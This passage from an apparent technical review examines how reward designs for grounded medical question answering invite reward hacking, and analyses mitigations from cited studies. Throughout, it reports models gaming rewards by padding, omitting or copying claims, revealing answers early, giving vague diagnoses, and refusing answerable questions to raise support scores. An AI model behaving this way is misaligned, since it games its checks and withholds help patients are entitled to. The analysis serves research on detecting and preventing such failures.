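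| Training reward | 7B: exact match | 7B: token F1 | 3B: exact match | 3B: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with two penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The policies trained on token F1 did worse than those trained on exact match, even when scored by token F1. In the larger model the difference was 0.025. Training on F1 was also less stable. The overall score dropped sharply at several points, each time mainly because the policy answered fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady.

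Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward giving 0 for both missing and wrong answers, so a policy loses nothing by giving up on a question it would have got wrong. This explains why the reward doesn't stop a policy from falling silent, but not why training on token F1 led to silence more than training on exact match did, since exact match also gives 0 in both cases. F1 should favour attempting an answer, because it often gives partial credit to a wrong one.

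The collapse is an ordinary training failure that a badly designed reward allowed. It isn't reward hacking, even in the weaker sense, because the score fell together with the answer rate. A developer who saw only the accuracy on attempted questions would miss the collapse.

To prevent it, Xu and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward if a rollout contains no search and another 0.1 if it contains no answer. The refusals disappeared and the scores rose above those for exact match. In medicine, though, penalizing every missing answer is a problem because the policy gets more reward for a wrong guess than for declining to answer, even when the passages don't settle the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead treats "not enough information" as a valid final answer when the evidence is insufficient.

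The search penalty requires the policy to run a search, but not to use the results. All three rewards and the tests compare the final answer with a reference. The experiment therefore shows how the rewards affect correctness in a system that retrieves passages, but not whether those passages supported the answers.

### Reasoning in the wrong place

In the same experiments, one version of the prompt told the policy to write its reasoning between two markers whenever it received new information. Late in training, the policy began to write more and more of these markers, some with nothing between them. Just before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. The reward was exact match on the final answer, so the markers did not directly increase it. They may have been common in rollouts that scored well.

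The medical studies of format exploits use multiple-choice exam questions and no retrieval, so they are evidence about format only. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical board exams. The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and the letter of its answer inside another. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. It was −1 for an invalid format, and otherwise 1 for the right letter and 0 for a wrong one.

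The policy first learned the format and then began to reason more concisely. Later it started the reasoning block with the answer, for example "The correct answer is C", followed by a short justification. It then began writing long step-by-step reasoning before the block and leaving only the conclusion inside, which the format check evidently accepted. By the end, the reasoning was back inside the block, though some answers still showed the earlier tricks.

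When Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, the policy switched to other wordings that revealed the answer. They also tried penalising wrong letters, but this made early answers more frequent and slightly lowered performance. They suspect that multiple-choice questions lead to this behaviour because the prompt already contains the possible answers.

The trained policy was about as accurate as a conventionally fine-tuned model on MedQA and beat it by about eight percentage points on health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. But its reasoning became less useful as an explanation. If a policy names a drug first and justifies it afterwards, a doctor has less reason to believe that the justification led to the choice.

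### Penalising the format exploits

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop both exploits with the reward

R = 1.0 × R_binary − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structural

R_binary is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. P_answer penalises early answers. A small language model turns the reasoning block into a vector and compares it with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The highest similarity becomes the penalty if it is above a threshold. P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

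The definition of R_binary doesn't cover correct answers in the wrong format, which are what a policy produces when an exploit succeeds. Suppose such an answer has a similarity of 0.8, which gives a penalty of 0.4. If R_binary is 1, the total is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the exploit still earns much more than careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which earns 0. If R_binary is 0, the total is −0.4, and the exploit earns less than that reasoning.

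Tarek and Beheshti trained two three-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for one pass over 1,000 MedQA questions. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a dataset they did not train on. The hacking rate is the share of answers that break either format rule.

| Model and training | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: hacking rate | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: hacking rate |
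|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama, fine-tuned without penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama, with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned without penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For Qwen on MedQA, the rate fell from 0.23 to 0.05, or from about 46 answers in 200 to 10, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of test questions. Llama's results are much weaker. With penalties, its rate on MedQA was lower than without them but still double the untrained rate, and its rate on MMLU-Pro was higher than in either of the other versions. The rise from 0.30 to 0.36 is only 12 answers, which could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that MMLU-Pro requires broader knowledge,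 which could explain the low accuracy, but it's not clear why it would make the model break a format rule.

"Hacking rate" is also a misleading name, because Qwen has a rate of 0.60 before any training on this reward. Its accuracy of 0.10 is well below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to produce a readable answer most of the time. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from learning to follow instructions, which is useful but different from unlearning an exploit.

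**Tarek and Beheshti compute the hacking rate with the same rules as the penalties.** A policy can lower the rate by revealing fewer answers early or by revealing them in words that the rules don't catch, which Zhang and colleagues had already observed. A separate comparison with different thresholds suggests that the rule for early answers was rarely triggered anyway. Without the penalties, it flagged at most 1% of responses, while 13% had too much text before the reasoning block. With the penalties, the figures were 0% and 2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving text into the block.

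Tarek and Beheshti also had two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, judge answers to 50 questions, but the results give no independent support for the fall in hacking. The judges' accuracy scores correlated at 0.62 for the model without penalties and 0.31 for the model with them. On format, reasoning quality, reward hacking and early answers, the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.06. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because correlations can be low when nearly all answers get the same score.

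Fifteen people without clinical training also compared ten pairs of answers each. They preferred the Llama model fine-tuned with penalties in 74 of 150 comparisons and untrained Llama in 25, and chose "both" or "neither" in the rest. The survey did not include the model fine-tuned without penalties, so the preference may come from fine-tuning in general.

### Rewarding format alone

In a small experiment, rewarding only the format of answers made a model follow the format more often but answer less accurately. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school math word problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The reward depended only on whether the final answer appeared between the required markers. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.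 Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, by which point compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060.

This is reward hacking in the strict sense because the reward rose while the answers got worse. The result comes from a single run of a very small model, with no medicine and no retrieval, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the reason for it probably does. A format reward gives right and wrong answers the same score, so nothing in training protects the ability to answer correctly. When the reward combined accuracy and format with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325.

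Format can also inflate a reward that is supposed to measure correctness. In another run, the policy earned a reward only if the correct number stood between the markers. This reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270, mostly because it now counted correct answers that it had previously missed for lack of markers. The share of answers with markers rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Accuracy, measured by the last number in each response with or without markers, rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

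The same thing can happen in a grounded system that adds a format score to its support reward or extracts claims only from a marked part of the answer. Its total reward may rise early in training just because more answers have the right layout. Developers can check this by plotting the format score separately and by scoring support on the full text of each answer, with or without the markers.

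## Choosing claims that are easy to support

A support reward scores only the claims an answer contains, so a policy can earn more by changing which claims it makes, without finding better evidence for any of them.

Under the reward used by Ji and colleagues, a policy can score higher by leaving out claims that are hard to support. Suppose the checker gives the constructed psoriasis answer the same four verdicts as before, but with full confidence. The claims score +1, +1, 0 and −1.5, so their average φ is 0.125. With r_base held at 0.5 and no format penalty, the reward is 0.5 × 1.125 = 0.56. If the policy drops the last two claims, φ rises to 1 and the reward to 1.00. Dropping them leaves the patient without an answer, and the two remaining claims have exactly the support they had before.

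The correctness term doesn't reliably prevent this. Dropping the two claims raises token F1 against the earlier reference answer from 0.45 to 0.56, because most of their words don't match the reference.

### Averages, counts and penalties

Adding a claim with score s to an answer that has n claims and an average score of φ changes the average by (s − φ) / (n + 1). A new claim therefore raises the reward only if it scores above the current average. If φ is 0.9, even a supported claim lowers the reward when the checker's confidence in it is 0.7. This reward encourages the policy to leave out false claims, but also correct ones that are harder for the checker to confirm.

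Besides omitting a hard claim, a policy can make it vague, surround it with trivially true claims, or refuse to answer. The table shows how a constructed example of each of these four strategies scores under three rewards: the average φ, the number of supported claims, and a penalty equal to the share of unsupported claims.

| Variant | Constructed answer | Average φ | Supported claims | Penalty |
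|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells. Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases. Eating psoriasis flakes has never given anyone a prion disease. Nobody catches a prion disease from food. | 0.125 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Omission | Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells. Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases. | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Vagueness | Psoriasis flakes are dead skin cells. Misfolded proteins cause prion diseases. The two diseases affect different parts of the body. What people eat can affect their health. | 1 | 4 | 0 |
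| Padding | The original answer, followed by: Psoriasis is a disease. Psoriasis affects the skin. Prion diseases affect the brain. Beef comes from cattle. | 0.56 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Refusal | I cannot answer medical questions. Please ask a doctor. | none | 0 | 0 |

Omitting bad claims improves a reward based on an average or a penalty, but not one based on a count. Padding the answer with easy claims can raise a count without limit. It also improves the average and the penalty, though neither reaches its best value while the bad claims remain. Vague claims score well under all three rewards.

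Refusing to answer mainly helps a model when the reward includes a penalty, because a refusal contains no claims to penalise. The average over its claims, φ, is zero divided by zero, so the developers have to choose a value. If they set φ to 0, a refusal scores below the original answer but above any answer whose φ is negative. If they set it to 1, a refusal scores as well as a perfect answer.

### Shorter answers

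The closest evidence on omission in grounded answering comes from outside medicine. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, partly on questions about long web texts included in the prompt. For these questions, an answer earned a reward of 1 if a language model judge found every claim supported by the text, and 0 otherwise. The judge could subtract up to 0.2 for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for thin content.

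An all-or-nothing reward gives a model an especially strong incentive to omit claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims has a 49% chance of earning the reward, while an answer with six has a 74% chance. The deduction for thin content is too small to offset this, because a fully supported answer with little detail still earns 0.8, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim earns nothing.

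Wang and colleagues tested the models on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about supplied documents. MiMo's support rate rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but its answers shrank from 14.2 claims to 6.2. Multiplying these figures shows that unsupported claims fell from 2.1 to 0.3 per answer, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 5.9. Each answer therefore lost about six supported claims and fewer than two unsupported ones. Qwen3-4B's answers also shrank, from 8.5 claims to 4.5.

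Some of the lost claims may have been superfluous, but Wang and colleagues describe overly brief, uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments. The rise in the support rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored this test.

Selecting training answers for precision can shrink a model's answers even without reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of 3,000 general questions, then fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest factual precision, which is the support rate measured against web search results. The model did not see these results, so the study concerns factuality rather than answering from passages. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of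 supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Chen and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning on precision alone taught the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. A single correct fact gives perfect precision and is much easier to produce than 50 facts without a mistake. However, their published comparison of rewards shows a different problem, with the number of supported claims rising to 30.0 when precision was the only reward.

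One likely reason is the formula, which divides the number of supported claims F by the total number of claims T plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one supported claim and no others then earns 1/2, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, earns 50/51. Adding one to T removes most of the incentive to give a one-line answer. It has little effect on an answer that already has 40 claims, where one more supported claim adds very little reward.

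### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

Chen and colleagues found that the model could raise precision by saying true things that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked it who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer combines omission with padding and scores very well on both precision and the number of supported claims.

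They then compared rewards built from three parts:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards general quality and relevance. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the answer over the original model's.

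| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

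Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest precision but also the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general, correct statements that were less relevant to the question. The size of the change is surprising, because at λ = 0.01 going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Part of the change may be due to chance, but the win rate falls again in the last row, where the detail term is ten times as strong, which makes the pattern more convincing.

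*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model, describes both padding and omission. Its developers subtract a multiple of the hallucination rate, the share of claims that are false or unverified, from a task reward for answer quality. They observe that a model can lower this rate by adding correct statements of little value, which they call redundancy-induced dilution. It can also shorten its answers to avoid penalties, which they call penalty-induced conservatism.

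A model can also pad an answer by repeating the same claim. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect precision score by repeating ten times that he is a human. They report that models trained to write obvious or repetitive biographies easily exceed 80% precision without conveying much knowledge.

### Vague diagnoses and rare diseases

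In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope, then lists up to ten possible diagnoses and the tests that would separate them. A larger model compares the list with the real diagnosis. The trained model has no retrieved passages to cite, but the same choice between specific and safe claims arises.

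The policy learned two ways to earn reward without improving its diagnoses. It used broad categories that match many diseases, which the larger model tended to accept. It also added rare diseases to every case, because a few training cases had a rare disease as the answer. Some of these additions were impossible for the patient, for example because of the patient's sex.

A vague diagnosis is like a vague claim in a grounded answer. "Metastatic tumor" is correct far more often than any particular tumor, but it does much less to guide treatment. Adding rare diseases to a list of diagnoses pads it with guesses, which increases the reward when a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list earns credit and wrong ones carry little penalty.

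Hua and colleagues make the reward depend on the right diagnosis's position in the list. If it is at position i, the reward is e^(−i/τ) divided by the sum of e^(−j/τ) over all positions j. The constant τ sets how quickly the reward falls with position. A longer list has a larger sum and therefore a smaller reward, but the difference can be tiny. With τ = 0.8 and the right diagnosis in first place, going from five entries to ten lowers the reward by about 0.001. With τ = 1.5, it lowers the reward by about 0.017.

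| Reward for the list | Average entries | Right diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any hit, otherwise 0 | 9.56 | 62.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% |
| τ = 0.8 at first, 1.5 after test results | 7.39 | 64.8% |

With the simple hit-or-miss reward, the policy filled nearly all ten places in its list of diagnoses. A constant τ of 1.5 shortened the lists but made them omit the right diagnosis more often. Changing τ between the two stages avoided most of these extra omissions.

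Hua and colleagues penalize vague and impossible entries directly by subtracting 0.3 and withholding the reward for the diagnosis. The larger model checks each entry for contradictions with the real diagnosis or with basic medical knowledge. It also compares the entry with the similar but wrong diagnoses that pathologists had considered in the original case, and rejects it as too broad if it matches most of them. This is a sensible test for vagueness, but only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of such diagnoses. The researchers also don't report how often the two shortcuts occurred or compare results with and without the penalty.

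One of their examples suggests that the penalty didn't eliminate vague lists. The trained policy read a case of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, on a patient's eyelid. Eight of its first ten suggestions began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic mesenchymal tumor", and Kaposi sarcoma was not on the list. The policy named it only after receiving test results. A single case can't show how common such lists are.

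### Paying for what the answer should contain

The direct remedy for omission is a recall term, which rewards an answer for covering the facts it should contain, but those facts are hard to identify. One method, used in the VeriScore checker, divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims for the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues reject this method because the median is a poor guide to how many facts a given question needs, and because the result can exceed 1.

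*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a factual checklist for each question before training. A program can then measure recall as the share of listed facts that the answer contains. However, somebody has to produce and check the lists, and a good answer may contain a relevant fact missing from its list. The paper also penalises excessive length, presumably because a reward for coverage would otherwise encourage long answers.

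Counting claims takes less computation, but it encourages padding again. Wang and colleagues rewarded answers based on how many claims they made relative to the untrained model's answers. The answers grew longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those compared on all three long-answer benchmarks. They also tried having a judge choose the more informative of the two answers. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized errors in the untrained model's longer answers.

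The relevance term used by Chen and colleagues worked better, with a win rate above 50% and precision about 23 points above the original model's. It requires another language model call for every answer, and the policy can learn to score well with that judge without giving better answers. GPT-4o's preference for the trained answers is some evidence that this did not happen, but no people checked the results.

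Weighting facts by importance, instead of only counting them, lets one essential fact outweigh many trivial ones. The task reward in *Baichuan-M3* uses a list of criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Suppose the criteria for the psoriasis question give +8 for saying that eating the flakes doesn't cause prion disease, +4 for explaining that they are dead skin, and −8 for denying that anyone can catch a prion disease from food. The original answer does all three, so it earns (8 + 4 − 8 + 8) / 20 = 0.6. The score stays at 0.6 if the answer drops both risky claims about prion disease, but rises to 1 if it drops only the false one.

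Criteria also create shortcuts. The Baichuan developers found that their earlier model learned to write long, templated answers and to add rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of errors. They now add criteria when the model's answers show a frequent fault and remove them once the fault disappears. Medical experts review each new criterion, so the method requires skilled work throughout training.

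### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

*Baichuan-M3* changes the hallucination penalty in two ways. First, software groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true claim no longer lowers the penalty. Second, each remaining claim gets a weight, and the penalty becomes the total weight of false or unverified claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

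The developers intend the weights to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones. But a claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which isn't the same as its clinical importance. "Psoriasis is a disease" closely matches the sentence it came from, so it would get a weight near 1. A claim extracted from a long, complicated sentence might get a lower weight, even if a treatment depended on it. The grouping should stop a model from repeating claims, but the weights seem unlikely to stop it from padding its answer with different trivial facts.

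The second change makes the penalty depend on the task reward:

R = R_task + λ(R_task) × R_fact

R_fact is the weighted penalty, which lies between −1 and 0. The factor λ rises along an S-shaped curve, from about 0.01 at the lower threshold of 0.75, through 0.5 at the midpoint, to 0.99 at the upper threshold of 0.95. The policy can therefore learn to give useful answers before errors are penalized heavily, which reduces the incentive to stay silent early in training.

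The drawback is that weak answers can be barely penalized for errors. The gate can even give a better answer less reward. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims fail, its total reward is about 0.75 when its task reward is 0.75, but only 0.65 when its task reward is 0.95. Raising the task reward from the lower threshold to the upper one reduces the total reward whenever more than about a fifth of the weighted claims fail. This may seldom matter in practice, since the hallucination rates in the experiments were below 10%.

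The final model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, only slightly below the 66.2 of a version trained without the factual penalty. Its share of refuted claims was 2.45%, down from 4.68%, and its share of uncertain claims was 2.07%, down from 3.64%. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty achieved a similar reduction but greatly lowered the HealthBench score. The claim rates come from a more careful version of the training checker, so they aren't an independent measure. They also don't show how many of the remaining claims were trivial, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the gate.

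### Filtering out uninformative claims

CORE, the filter developed by Jiang and colleagues, removes trivial and repeated claims before the checker sees them. Its users first write a set of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, or have a language model write them. For biographies, these include "the person exists" and "the person breathes". A model then estimates how probable each claim is, given those statements, and the claim's weight is

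w = −log P(claim given the obvious statements)

A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets 3.0. The filter selects the claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no selected claim entails another. Because extraction can introduce errors, it also requires a set share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from. Subtracting a small amount from every weight excludes claims that add almost nothing.

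If the filter removed the four additions from the padded psoriasis answer, the support rate would return from 6/8 to 2/4. The filter also penalizes some hedging. If an answer says that a coin landed on both heads and tails, ordinary scoring gives 50% because one half is right. CORE keeps the combined claim, which is false, and gives 0. Jiang and colleagues report that trivial or repetitive additions could make corrupted biographies score above clean ones under ordinary precision, but not under CORE.

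The CORE filter needs a suitable list of obvious statements for each medical field. It also has to compare claims with one another, which takes up to 1,560 directed comparisons for 40 claims, though these can run in parallel, so the delay may be small. A more serious drawback for medicine is that the filter favors surprising claims, which aren't always the important ones. "Seek urgent help for severe chest pain" is predictable advice and might get little weight, though leaving it out could be dangerous. CORE also doesn't address omissions, so the two-sentence psoriasis answer still gets a perfect support rate, because the filter can assess only the claims an answer contains.

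### When leaving something out is right

One objection is that medical systems should leave out risky claims. The false sentence about food in the original answer could hurt someone, so removing only that sentence should raise φ, and it does, from 0.125 to 0.67. Also removing the unverified sentence about eating flakes raises φ to 1. This may also be right in a grounded system if the answer says that the passages don't settle the question. The two-sentence answer doesn't say so, and the patient can't tell that the system avoided her question.

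How readily a policy should refuse depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. On short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal, so refusing earns more reward on average when the chance of being right is below 10%. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, that threshold would rise to 55%. A threshold that high may be reasonable for a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, but it is far too cautious for one about whether a skin cream stains clothes.

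Developers can distinguish warranted refusal from evasion by testing the policy on questions when they know whether the evidence contains the answer. For example, they can ask what causes prion diseases, once with Passage B in the evidence and once with only Passage A. If training makes the policy refuse more often only when Passage B is missing, it has become better at recognising gaps. If refusals also rise when Passage B is present, the policy is declining questions it could have answered.

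The test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of the two, and its accuracy on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. That increase alone is little evidence of better judgement, because a model that refused every question would score 100% on these problems.

On TriviaQA, a set of answerable trivia questions, correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2% and wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. The remainder, presumably refusals, rose from almost nothing to 40%, so refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a harder set, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct ones also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. None of these questions were medical or came with passages, so the developer of a medical system would have to repeat the test with medical questions and passages.

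In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend including the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

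## Copying sentences from the retrieved passages

A policy can raise its support rate by copying sentences from the passages, without dropping any claims. A checker rarely rejects a sentence that appears word for word in the evidence, so copying earns reward with little risk.

### Why copying pays

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which the policy copied n_c and wrote the other n_a itself. If the checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the self-written ones, the answer has n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a supported sentences. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives the decomposition that Pham and colleagues use:

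R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

Suppose 98% of copied sentences are supported (s_c = 0.98), as are 85% of the sentences the policy writes itself (s_a = 0.85). A policy that copies 30% of its sentences then earns a reward of 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.889. If it copies 70%, it earns 0.941. In both cases, 15% of the sentences it writes itself are unsupported.

The argument holds only if s_c is higher than s_a, which the formula does not establish. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models on four general datasets, before any training on the reward. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of five words that also occurs in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half its words were copied. The checker rejected self-written sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. The gap also appears in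 RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the errors. There, 12.2% of self-written sentences contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

Copying therefore prevents mistakes, and copied sentences deserve a high reward. But rewarding them doesn't measure how well the policy handles evidence when it has to explain something in its own words. The reward also favours self-written sentences that stay close to the source's wording. When Pham and colleagues sorted self-written sentences by similarity to the nearest passage sentence, the checker accepted 75% of the least similar third and 91% of the most similar third.

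Researchers in automatic summarization had met the same problem earlier. *FEQA* (2020) observed that systems which copy sentences from a document are largely faithful to it, and that factual errors become more common as summaries move further from the original wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues asked whether newer methods were more faithful or just copied more. They plotted how faithful a summarizer is at each level of copying and used the curve as a control. The newer methods did not consistently beat the control at the same level of copying. A selector trained to pick faithful but reworded summaries did beat it, so summaries can become more faithful without more copying.

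### What training on the support rate did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support rate, using 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. ASQA contains factual questions that call for long answers. Its exact match score only checks whether the short reference answers appear somewhere in the response, so it is looser than the usual one. The table shows results on ASQA test questions, in percent except for length. The vacuous share is the share of supported self-written sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question.

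| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous share | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
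| DPO, copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but by the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentences written by the model itself. The answers had also shrunk to about a fifth of their original length and contained far fewer of the facts that the questions asked for.

The same training made Llama-3.1-8B copy less. Its copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6, while its reward rose to 99.8 and its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Monitoring copying alone would have missed this failure. The policy had settled on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which follow from almost any question about a film or a song.

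A KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues argue that no other penalty strength would solve the problem. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. If two answers were equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first becomes about 12 times as likely as the second with β at 0.04, the value used here, and about 1.3 times as likely with β at 0.4. A stronger penalty weakens the preference for high-reward answers equally, whether they earned the reward by copying or by careful writing.

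The copy penalty targets copying more directly by subtracting λ times the answer's copy share from the reward. This experiment used it together with the KL penalty. Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference s_c − s_a in the model's own answers (0.071 here), so that a copied sentence should earn no more than a self-written one. Copying fell sharply, but the policy refused almost two thirds of the questions instead.

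This is probably because a fully supported answer with a copy share of 40% now earns 1 − 0.071 × 0.4 = 0.97, while a refusal copies nothing and earns 1 if the checker accepts it. The checker usually accepted refusals, since the average reward of 92.0 would require it to accept about 88% of their sentences even if every real answer had earned full support. Across all five test sets and four models, a language model judge found that 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

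Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of finished answers and makes the better-supported one more probable. It also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most two percentage points, the increase was much smaller, from 38.8 to 44.9, and exact match barely fell. Matching the pairs is a useful precaution, but it doesn't fully prevent the increase in copying.

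### Authored-Sentence Credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences in the base models' answers an update would make more probable. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would increase for 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. It would increase for 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous sentences that the policy wrote itself, only slightly more than for the copied ones.

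Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence has to pass three tests:

1. Copy test: fewer than half of the sentence's words lie in runs of five or more words from the passages.
2. Vacuity test: the checker does not accept the sentence when it receives the question in place of the passages.
3. Support test: the checker gives a probability above 0.5 that the passages support the sentence.

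A sentence that fails any test gets a credit of 0. One that passes all three gets

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

where p is the checker's probability of support. The credit rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so the policy earns more for a sentence the checker is sure of than for one that barely passes.

ASC then applies GRPO's advantage formula to each sentence, comparing it with all the sentences in the group's answers. The constructed example below has two answers to the psoriasis question, passages A and B as evidence, and invented probabilities.

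| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage under ASC | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: Touching the flakes does not spread the disease. | copied | 0 | −0.79 | +1 |
| Answer 1: Psoriasis produces flakes. | vacuous | 0 | −0.79 | +1 |
| Answer 1: Psoriasis makes skin cells pile up and fall off. | passes, p = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.56 | +1 |
| Answer 2: A few people got a prion disease from infected beef. | passes, p = 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.83 | −1 |
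| Answer 2: Nobody catches a prion disease from food. | unsupported | 0 | −0.79 | −1 |

Under the ordinary support reward, the first answer earns 1 and the second 0.5. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied sentence and the vacuous one, and makes the useful sentence about beef less likely. ASC gets the direction right for all five.

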